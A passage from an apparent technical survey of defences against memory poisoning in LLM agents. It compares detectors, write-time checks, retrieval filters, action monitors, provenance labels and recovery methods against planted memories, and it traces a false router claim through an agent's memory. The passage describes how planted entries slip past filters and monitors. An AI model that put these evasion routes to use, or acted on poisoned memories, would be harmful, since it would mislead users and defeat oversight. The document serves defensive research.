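Poisoning may also be much rarer than one document in a thousand. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. At that rate, PromptArmor would produce about 5 real alerts and 10,000 false ones for every million pages. Their survey counted all kinds of injections, not just attempts to change memory, so an even smaller share of the alerts could be real memory attacks.

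False-alarm rates also depend on what harmless text the agent reads. Karunanidhi tested ten set-ups, including Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs. Some of the harmless text was ordinary, and some contained words that often appear in attacks. The table shows six of the ten set-ups.

| Screener | Injections in tool results caught | Ordinary text flagged | Harmless text with suspicious words flagged |
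|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa v2 | 66.0% | 3.9% | 42.8% |
| LLM Guard | 65.6% | 3.9% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.2% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 93.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, all stages, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

An agent that handles email for a security team, whose members discuss attacks all day, would set off the first two screeners far more often than an agent that books travel. Asking a small general-purpose model to judge the text worked better than most of the specialised tools. But every attack in this comparison was an instruction to the model, so the figures don't cover attacks that contain no instructions, which are harder to detect.

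### Links that ask to be remembered

Keyword matching is more practical for attacks with a fixed form, such as the promotional links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft published search rules that security teams can run on their own records to find links to AI assistants whose pre-filled prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". One rule searches email, another searches Microsoft Teams messages, and a third lists the users who clicked, if the company has turned on Microsoft's link-checking service. The sample rules cover the past week, and a team can extend that to 30 days.

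A match shows that a link arrived or that somebody clicked it, but not whether an assistant saved anything, so the team still has to check the assistant's memory for that user. Clicking a button on an ordinary web page may leave no trace in any of these records, so Microsoft suggests running the same search on browser histories and web traffic logs. The search would miss a click from before the search period, though any memory it created could still be in use.

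The rules match single words, including "memory", "future" and "cite". They would therefore flag a harmless button that asks an assistant to summarise an article and cite the source, and they might miss a promotional prompt in French. Microsoft reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The search would also miss the Tarn 5 case, because the forum post contains no link to an assistant.

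### The memory write

A check made when an entry is written to memory examines the exact text that the agent will later retrieve, rather than a whole document that the agent may mostly ignore. Aegis screens each entry in four stages. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules about hostile wording and, in some cases, queries a language model. Aegis refused none of the 360 plain false statements that Karunanidhi submitted, although the results in the table make it look like a strong filter.

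The false statements made up about 1.2% of the memory, and they cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85.0% to 30.0%. There were no refusals in 360 attempts, so the true refusal rate is unlikely to be above about 1%. The result is easier to believe because Karunanidhi had a commercial reason to hope for a better one.

Much of the screening's success with injections also came from its search for secrets, which reacted to text resembling passwords rather than to signs of an injection. Before the language model was used, Aegis caught 155 of the 250 injections in tool results, all through this search. The rules about hostile wording caught none, so only the language model could have caught an injection that contained nothing like a password.

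Karunanidhi argues that no filter that reads only an entry's text can do better with false facts. That seems right, but a check at write time can also compare the new entry with existing ones. The user's real number of playlists was in the same memory, so this comparison might have revealed the conflict. Aegis does not make that comparison when it screens a write.

In the MemPoison benchmark, Gao and colleagues compared twelve defences, including a write-time consistency check of this general kind, across ten models. The table gives the share of tests in which planted memories produced the attacker's intended answer.

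| Defence | One harmful entry | Entries that do harm together | Entry that waits for a trigger | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check at the write | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
| Combination of three defences | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

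The consistency check removed about nine-tenths of the corruption caused by single harmful entries, but only a little over half of the corruption caused by several entries together. A check that examines entries one at a time has no basis for rejecting any of the notes about the company's two servers, or the rule about who receives the monthly financial report.

Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks stopped. On average, the write-time defences blocked 40.19% of the single harmful entries before they reached memory. Attacks that combined several entries often failed later, because the search did not return all of them. When it did, the entries corrupted the answer in 83.6% of cases. Among the entries that waited for a trigger, 47.16% got past the defences, were retrieved and caused the wrong answer.

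None of the defences in the table made the agents much less accurate. Without an attack, the agents answered 94.40% of questions correctly with no defence and 93.71% with the consistency check. But these clean runs only left out the planted entry, so they may not show how the check handles a genuine change. If the company moves to a new server, a true note about the move conflicts with memory just as a false one would, and the check cannot determine from the conflict which note is right.

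Plausible text is hard to filter, as another of the defences shows. A standard perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It reduced corruption only to 58.64%, and it lowered accuracy without an attack to 61.28%. Such a filter can miss well-written false statements, which are not improbable text, and may flag real notes full of names and codes. Gao and colleagues had to modify the filter before it became useful.

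The type of attack also affects how well a defence appears to work. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that content moderation and memory cleaning failed against the attack in which Dong and colleagues only talked to the agent, because the planted records contained plausible reasoning and looked harmless in context. In MemPoison, versions of the same two defences cut corruption by about half.

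### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* documents a free program that sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write. OWASP presents it as the reference implementation for ASI06, meaning a working example of how to defend against that category. Its detectors look for typical injection wording, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, entries of unusual size, and bursts of rapid changes. The developer writes a policy that determines whether the program allows an entry, removes part of it, sets it aside or blocks it. The program also takes snapshots of the memory, so an operator can restore an earlier state.

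According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the program caught 37 of 40 attacks in the project's June 2026 test and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. A typical check took 59 microseconds, so a developer could run the program on everything.

Fifteen harmless samples are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were nearly 20%, a test of 15 samples would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. At that rate, the example with 10,000 documents would produce almost 2,000 false alarms.

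The choice of attacks matters more, because none of the 40 tested a plausible falsehood. They came from four categories: injection wording, changes to protected entries, leaked secrets and oversized entries. The program missed two access keys and one large entry and caught the rest. A short false note about the Tarn 5's updates would not trigger these detectors, because it contains no secret or hostile wording and changes no protected entry. The roadmap scheduled machine-learning anomaly detection for the third quarter of 2026, which might help with entries that look out of place but not with those that fit in.

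### The stored collection

A check on the whole store can look for changes over time. For entries that should never change, such as the user's identity, Agent Memory Guard records a hash, a short code computed from the contents. If someone alters the entry without going through the program, the code no longer matches. A mismatch is reliable evidence of tampering, but in most of the attacks in the research on agents, the agent saves a new false note in the usual way, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

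*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another advantage of auditing the store. Planting the content looks like a normal write, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. A monitor that starts afresh with each session cannot connect the two, but an audit across sessions might.

Some detectors look for one kind of bad entry. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) proposes SENTINEL, which targets records that imitate the agent's own past reasoning. It combines labels showing where an entry came from with an analysis of the entry's structure. An invented account of how the agent solved a problem may have a telltale structure, but a one-line fact about a router has hardly any structure to analyse.

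Users can also review the memory store themselves. Microsoft advises them to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and consider clearing everything if they have clicked on questionable links. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is several menus deep, under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories.

User review of stored notes is a useful defence, at least for facts about the users themselves, because they have information that no filter has. Anyone would notice a note giving their age as 102, and most people would notice an invented allergy or a preference for a brand they have never bought. False facts like these, stated in plain wording, are the hardest for text classifiers to detect.

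It works less well for facts about the world. A user who doesn't know how long the Tarn 5 gets updates will see nothing odd in a note that gives the figure as ten years. Microsoft's advice to delete unfamiliar entries is also hard to follow when the assistant saves things unprompted, because most of the genuine entries will be unfamiliar too. Users are unlikely to read a long list carefully, and an attack that takes effect the next day may come before their next review.

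Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. An assistant that recommends the Tarn 5 would probably mention the ten years of updates, and a user who asked for a source might learn that the assistant had none. But the user must first suspect the recommendation. Microsoft does not report testing how many planted memories people find with either method.

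### Retrieval

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers have concentrated their defences on retrieval. A check at retrieval has to examine only a few entries and can take the user's current request into account.

In the simplest design, a second model reads the retrieved entries and passes on a cleaned version. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in this role as a baseline. Such an auditor can remove an entry that tells the agent to send files to a stranger, but it has as little evidence as any other reader for recognising a false fact. *MemLineage* (2026) objects more generally that filters at retrieval assume the difference between good and bad entries is visible in the text, although summarising can erase it.

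A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares memory entries with one another. It retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each separately. If one memory leads to a different conclusion from the others, the system treats it as an anomaly and filters it out. It also stores a "lesson" about the failure, which it uses to guide later decisions. Suppose an agent has notes from three router reviews. Two lead it to recommend one router, and the third leads it to recommend another, the Tarn 5. A-MemGuard would drop the third note, and this check doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording or on any knowledge of routers.

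The method needs at least two records to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard, notes that the check is undefined for a single record, so the adapted version skips it and does not treat the record as safe. An agent that read a single forum thread about routers would probably have just one note on the subject. Disagreement with other records is also an imperfect sign that a record is false. When a user moves house, the new address disagrees with every older note about where they live and is the only correct one.

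*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95% of attacks. That figure may not apply to the design described in other sources, because the survey attributes A-MemGuard to a different team and describes it as a check on writes to memory.

### The later action

A monitor that tracks the agent's actions can catch an attack without recognising the planted text. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a lightweight version that uses only the log of the agent's tool calls and raises an alarm when the agent reads from memory and then sends something out. If the agent can get a planted address only through a memory tool, an attack that sends data there has to follow this pattern, and Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks.

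Many harmless sessions also involve reading from memory and then sending something out, such as when an assistant looks up a colleague's address and writes to them. In a test with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, the monitor raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. Even if one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of alerts, or about one in 26, would be real. In the earlier example, with 10 attacks in 10,000, at most about one alert in 250 would be real.

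Checking the recipient did not solve the problem, because it flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the organisation. Requiring both signs together still flagged 45% of them. Leong recommended the log monitor as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that advice in the current version.

The monitor's detection rate also depends on how memory is loaded. In tests with one model, it flagged all 39 attacks when the agent searched memory with a tool. It flagged none of 57 when the surrounding software supplied the memory automatically, because the log then contained no memory step. The same problem would apply to Hermes, which loads its memory automatically. Developers can fix this by logging automatic retrieval as a separate event, but that would not reduce the false alarms.

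A more ambitious monitor keeps track of what has happened and judges each action in that light. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, gave an agent a second memory that holds only information relevant to security, such as what the user asked for and any suspicious text so far. At each step *t*, a memory manager *M* updates these notes *m* using the latest step *s*, and a judge *J* then decides whether to approve the agent's next action *a*:

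*m*<sub>t</sub> = *M*(*m*<sub>t−1</sub>, *s*<sub>t−1</sub>), *d*<sub>t</sub> = *J*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *m*<sub>t</sub>).

If the decision *d* is a rejection, the agent stops and a person receives the judge's explanation. Both parts of the system, which the researchers call ShadowMem, run on one small model. They trained the model with rewards for correct decisions and for notes that led to correct decisions later.

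In one test, a hostile user led the agent through a series of tool calls that were harmless separately but damaging together. ShadowMem reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. These percentages are consistent with 2 of 24 attacks and 17 of 18 tasks, so both are rough estimates. In another test, hostile text appeared repeatedly in the web pages and messages that agents read. ShadowMem reduced the success rate from more than 90% to zero on all three models, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points.

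Without the training, the same design stopped every attack in the first test only because it rejected every task, including the harmless ones. PI-Detector, a competing defence, had a milder form of this problem. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, it blocked most injections but cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 62.2% to 24.3%.

Wang and colleagues state that their work does not cover memory poisoning. ShadowMem's notes start empty with each task, so they contain no record of an earlier session in which the agent saved something false. If a planted memory led the agent to send files to a stranger, the judge might still block it, since that would conflict with the user's request. It would have much less basis for blocking a recommendation of the wrong router, because that harm comes from advice and not from a tool call.

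### Attackers who adapt

Most of these detectors were tested against fixed attacks, such as the cases in MPBench and MemPoison, which did not change in response to the defences. Karunanidhi had a model write the false statements in a single attempt. Karunanidhi also built software to test an attacker who adapts, but did not finish those tests in time for the paper. OWASP's project had planned such tests but not run them when Help Net Security described it in June.

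ShadowMem had the most demanding evaluation. When the attacker knew how the system worked and targeted both of its parts, the success rate in the test with a hostile user rose from 8.3% to 12.5%, which is probably one more attack out of 24. The researchers then let the attacker read the judge's explanations and use a strong coding agent to improve each attempt. This raised the success rate to 16.7%, and to 25.0% when the attacker could also read the security notes. Few real attackers would have that much access, so the 12.5% rate is probably more relevant to an ordinary deployment.

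*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard works against an earlier attack, MemoryGraft, but fails against the new one the paper introduces. The paper also proposes SENTINEL as an alternative to A-MemGuard, so its researchers had some interest in that result, and an independent test would be more convincing.

Karunanidhi regards any result against an attacker who does not adapt as an upper limit on how well a defence works. On that view, a company could expect PromptArmor to score at most about 42.50% on weak-signal cases against someone who can test and revise the text before planting it.

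## Tests of safer memory design

A plausible falsehood is hard to detect from its wording, so some defences instead limit what a memory can do. Developers can narrow what an agent saves, keep its background reading separate from the user's conversation, record where each note came from, and require a check before an outside claim leads to a payment or an email. Researchers tested several of these measures in 2026, but others are still only recommendations. Most of the tests used simulated users and attackers who did not adapt to the defences.

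### Rules on what to save

In tests by Dash and colleagues, Hermes, which has looser rules on saving to memory, stored far more plain falsehoods than OpenClaw. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Torres and colleagues tested such rules directly on the office assistants they had attacked with emails and calendar invitations.

The defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each proposed memory before the agent saves it, under one of three policies. The table shows how many planted memories got through when the attacker used polite, descriptive wording, which was the hardest kind to catch.

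| Policy | How it decides | Planted memories saved |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | The model answers yes or no on whether the memory will be useful | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Medium | The model scores origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and a formula decides | At least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini, 70–84% with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Strict | The model fills in a seven-point checklist, and a second model looks for signs that the text manipulated the first | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

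The medium policy's arithmetic helps explain its weak results. The model scores a memory's type *t* and origin *o* from 0 to 1, and ordinary code calculates its vulnerability:

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*).

The policy rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction (*t* = 1) from an untrusted email (*o* = 0.2) scores 0.8 and fails, but a workflow (*t* = 0.7) from the same email scores 0.56 and passes. New contact details (*t* = 0.1) score only 0.08, so the group's main attack, an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, passes this test whoever sent it. A separate usefulness test could still reject it, but a changed address looks useful.

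The strict policy first rejects any memory that the model flags as potentially changing the agent's behaviour harmfully. It then combines scores for criteria such as source, contradictions with other memories, and verifiability. The Tarn 5 claim could pass. If the model did not flag this statement about router updates, the claim could score zero for source and verifiability but full marks for everything else, giving it a total of 0.6, above the required 0.4.

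AM-Sentry can also screen memories after a search returns them. The screen drops memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions without a trusted source, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source. With both the strict policy and the screen, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three larger models and 20% with Llama. Without a defence, the success rate was about 60% (probably of retrievals).

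The defenses seemed to impair ordinary work only slightly. The agents processed a simulated week of 32 emails and invitations, then answered questions and did tasks, some of which depended on details that had changed during the week. The test scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct ones. With the A-Mem memory system, scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models under the strict policy or the screen. With ExpeL, they fell more as the policies tightened.

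This test may miss the main drawback of a strict policy. The five sample messages that Torres and colleagues print all come from inside the user's company, but a strict policy is most likely to reject genuine news from outside it, such as a supplier's new address. They also chose the formula's weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it. AM-Sentry still relies on a model to interpret the text, so it shares some of a detector's weaknesses.

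### Keeping outside reading separate

Zhang and colleagues proposed four changes but tested none of them. They suggested running heartbeats in isolated contexts instead of the user's own session, making background activity more visible, storing each memory's source with it, and applying stricter checks to memories from background reading before sensitive tasks.

With isolation, the software would open a fresh context for each heartbeat, let the agent read its sources there, and pass only a short report to the main session. A forum post that the agent did not report could not influence an answer an hour later. But if the heartbeat could still write to the shared long-term memory, a false claim saved there would reach the user's next session. OpenClaw already offers fresh sessions for heartbeats, but no published test appears to measure how much they help.

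*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter separation. A second model with no tools searches untrusted memory. The main agent receives only a handle, a reference it can pass along but cannot read. Before the content can reach the main agent or a sensitive tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user or another model then approves or rejects it.

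The group proved a property of this design and checked the core of the proof by computer. Take two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memories differ. If the confirmation screens and decisions (*DT*) are the same in both runs, the agent's behaviour (*Beh*) is also the same:

*DT*(*ρ*₁) = *DT*(*ρ*₂) ⟹ *Beh*(*ρ*₁) = *Beh*(*ρ*₂).

Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only through something that appeared on a confirmation screen. On Trojan Hippo, whose planted emails are designed to take effect in a later session, no attack succeeded when language models made the decisions. The proof does not cover bad approvals, though. Approvals also last, so once the user has approved an address for the email tool, the agent can reuse it in that tool for a different purpose.

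PerMIT builds on information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to prompt injection. It plans the task separately from the untrusted data and attaches permissions to each piece of data, so hostile text cannot redirect the plan. Fides, from the same year, enforces similar rules with labels. According to *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), both protect the path from prompt to action within a single session, so their results do not show what happens when an agent stores a claim and retrieves it weeks later. Karunanidhi adds that these controls limit what untrusted data can cause, but that a false fact can do harm simply because the agent believes it.

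### Labels that survive rewriting

If a note's source is recorded only in its text, that record can disappear the next time a model summarises the note. The surrounding software can prevent this by storing the source in a separate label that the model cannot edit. When the agent merges or rewrites notes, the new note inherits the label of its least trusted source. Before a risky action, the software reads the label and ignores any claim in the note that the user approved the action.

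*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* applies this rule to each claim *q* in a memory. The claim can have no more authority than the weakest of the sources *o*<sub>i</sub> that support it:

authority(*q*) ≤ min authority(*o*<sub>i</sub>).

The software then checks whether that authority is enough for the risk of the action. An outside source is enough for looking something up, but a purchase needs the user's recorded confirmation. In tests on synthetic cases without a defence, memories written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model led to the attacker's action 93% of the time. With correct labels, the check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and still allowed actions the user had confirmed.

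Louck's system, TMA-NM, covers three ways a claim's untrusted origin can be obscured: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another. Outside content can lead to an action only if the user authorises that specific action or two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, support the value it uses; agreement among untrusted sources, such as five forum accounts, does not count.

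Across eight models, these three methods worked 68% of the time on undefended agents and never on agents using TMA-NM. Louck also tested attacks with up to eight sessions between planting and use. These still succeeded 51–61% of the time on undefended agents, and none succeeded with the defence. The labels also survived when Mem0 rewrote the stored text.

The rule forbids the action that counts as a successful attack, so a rate of zero mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. The result also depends on correct labels at the start, but the promotional links in Microsoft's study would wrongly get the user's label.

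Labels can also spread too widely. If an agent reads a hostile email and a genuine invoice in one session, a simple system marks everything it writes afterwards as untrusted. *MemLineage* instead estimates how strongly each earlier memory influenced a new one and passes the untrusted label only along strong links. The risk is that the estimates fade over repeated rewriting. In one simulated schedule, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous one's strength, so the fifth has

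0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

A system that ignored links weaker than 0.3 would lose track of the origin by then.

### Ranking memories by trust

Instead of blocking outside memories, a system can rank them lower in search results. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, which adds a bonus for trusted sources to each memory's similarity score. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

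0.7 × (weight on trust) / (weight on similarity),

where 0.7 is the difference between the two trust scores. With the product's default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold is 0.175. The planted falsehoods, worded to resemble the expected questions, had an advantage of 0.32. The defence therefore did almost nothing, and the agent answered 31.7% of questions correctly, compared with 30.0% without it.

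Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and marked the genuine evidence as untrusted, as if it had arrived by email or from a website. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the search no longer returned any of the evidence. Such a memory would be useless even without planted content if genuine information came through an untrusted channel.

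Karunanidhi suggests a quota instead, which would limit outside memories to part of the search results but keep trusted memories from pushing them out entirely. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet. A quota would also let a false note through if it was the only note on the subject.

### Showing a label or enforcing it

Developers can show the model a memory's label and trust it to be careful, or have software enforce the label. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared these approaches over 60 simulated sessions in which an assistant paid invoices and sent reports for invented companies. Outside documents contained planted content and genuine details, such as a supplier's new bank account. In the enforced version, the software asked the simulated user to confirm any outside detail before acting on it. The simulated user wrongly approved one in ten planted values.

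| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests done correctly without asking, no attack: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
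| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to keep four models from using untrusted memories. When a request needed a real action and only untrusted memories were available, the two Claude models and Gemini never used them, in 566 cases. Llama used them in 347 of 349. When both trusted and untrusted memories were in view, all six models either used the trusted one or used neither, so the labels failed mainly when no trusted memory was available. A developer who relies on the model to follow the labels would have to test it again after every update, which is a good reason to enforce them.

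With every model, the enforced version added an exchange with the user to 14% of requests in runs without an attack. Each of these runs had 105 requests with a known correct answer and 15 genuine details that came only from outside sources. The assistant had to ask the user about each detail the first time it needed it. The software then stored the answer as the user's own statement and did not ask again. Louck reports no loss of usefulness from a similar rule, but counts a request for confirmation as correct behaviour rather than as a loss of usefulness.

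Showing labels without enforcing them hindered the cautious models more because of how the memory merged notes. It combined the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject and labeled the result untrusted, so the assistant asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate fixed this.

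How well confirmation works also depends on the user's attention. When the simulated user approved half of the planted values, attacks on Llama succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% when the user approved one in ten. Motwani did not test real people, who might do worse after dozens of prompts. Rehberger recommends that users confirm a memory before the assistant saves it, but this has not been tested in this way either. It would probably produce more prompts, since agents save many things they never use.

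In a less selective defence, Motwani deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions. This expiry limited how long planted content could stay in memory before taking effect, but it also deleted genuine details. Three models had lost no genuine details without a defence; with expiry, 1–4% of their requests lacked a detail they needed. Expiring only the exact text of tool results had no effect on attacks, because the agent's own notes about that text remained.

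### The Tarn 5 claim with its label attached

Suppose the agent reads the false claim about the Tarn 5 during a heartbeat, and the software labels the agent's note with the forum's name, the page and the date. Later the agent merges that note with others on routers. The merged note reads "Tarn 5: ten years of updates", but its label still includes the forum's name.

A month later, the user tells the agent to choose a router and order it. The agent picks the Tarn 5, and without a label the order goes through. With an enforced label, the software finds that the choice depends on a memory from an outside source, stops the purchase and shows the user where the claim came from. The user then checks the manufacturer's support page before any money is spent, finds that updates last two years, and cancels.

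The result may be different if the user only asks for advice. Louck's system does not block advice, and false memories continued to influence answers under every defence Louck tested. If the agent recommends the Tarn 5 without mentioning the forum, the user may reply, "Order the Tarn 5." Because the product name then comes from the user, a system that trusts the user's words would not block the purchase. To prevent this, the agent would have to show the source when it gives the advice. PerMIT would require a check earlier, since its main agent cannot read the forum claim until someone has approved it.

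A label records where a claim came from, not whether it is true. An accurate post about the Tarn 5 would get the same label as the false one, and the manufacturer's own page could be wrong. The user may not know the correct value. Motwani's simulated user always supplied it, but a real user might search for the Tarn 5, find the same forum thread and approve the false claim.

An agent that refused all outside information would avoid the false post but be much less useful. People want an agent to read about unfamiliar products and to notice when a supplier changes its bank account. Even without a defence, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts in Motwani's outside documents. This protects the user from a false account number, but the assistant then can't pay a supplier without asking.

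Jiang and colleagues try to reduce the number of checks by sharing approvals. Once enough users have approved the same memory for the same tool, others can use it without confirming it themselves. In tests with communities of up to 90 automated agents, none of the direct injections got enough approvals to skip confirmation. A common mistake about a router is harder to block, because honest users might approve it.

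### Recovery after poisoning

Deleting the original note may not remove the claim. By the time the user notices the error, the agent may have copied the ten-year figure into a comparison of routers, a summary of the month's research and a record of its own recommendation. Agents in MemoryDojo also copied planted content into other records. A search for the forum's name would miss any copy that no longer named it as the source.

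Lineage records solve part of this problem by linking each new memory to the ones it came from. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained planted content. None of the planted items that the agents had saved remained in memory when lineage labels were used, but 67–93% remained without them, depending on the model, because the notes did not record a source.

Motwani did not measure how much good information was also lost. The labels covered whole sessions, so a genuine fact that the agent noted in the same session as a hostile document would be lost too. The more precise links in *MemLineage* should save more of these facts, but a missed link would leave a false copy in memory.

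*MemSecBench* tested whether agents could repair a poisoned memory without losing good memories. After a successful poisoning, the agent received a standard repair request that did not identify the planted content. On average across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the agent removed or neutralised that content in 86.3% of cases and kept all the good memories it needed to keep in 62.5%. It did both in only 56.1%, so many repairs that dealt with the planted content also damaged good memories.

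The result depended on the agent as well as the memory system. With A-MEM, OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 made a complete repair in 93.3% of cases, while Hermes running DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 21.2%. A developer would need to test recovery on the whole agent, and relying on the agent to repair its own memory is risky if nobody checks the result.

An operator can restore a snapshot of the agent's memory instead of finding every copy of a false claim. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard can restore snapshots, but none of these studies tests this as a way to recover. Restoring a snapshot from before the Tarn 5 post would remove every copy of the claim in that memory, along with everything true the agent learned in the following month. The operator also has to know when the poisoning happened, because even an older snapshot may already contain the false note.

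Combining snapshots with lineage could reduce the loss. The operator would restore the old version, then add back the later memories that did not depend on the forum post. This is a reasonable design, but it needs complete records from before the attack. An append-only log, which keeps old entries and adds each change as a new one, can provide the dates and order of events, but it shows which memories depended on the post only if the software recorded those links.

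Restoring memory does not undo what the agent already did based on the false claim. The router may already be on its way, and copies of the claim may remain in sent emails or working files that the agent will read again. The forum post may still be online, so the agent could save the claim again at its next heartbeat unless someone blocks the source or stores a correction.
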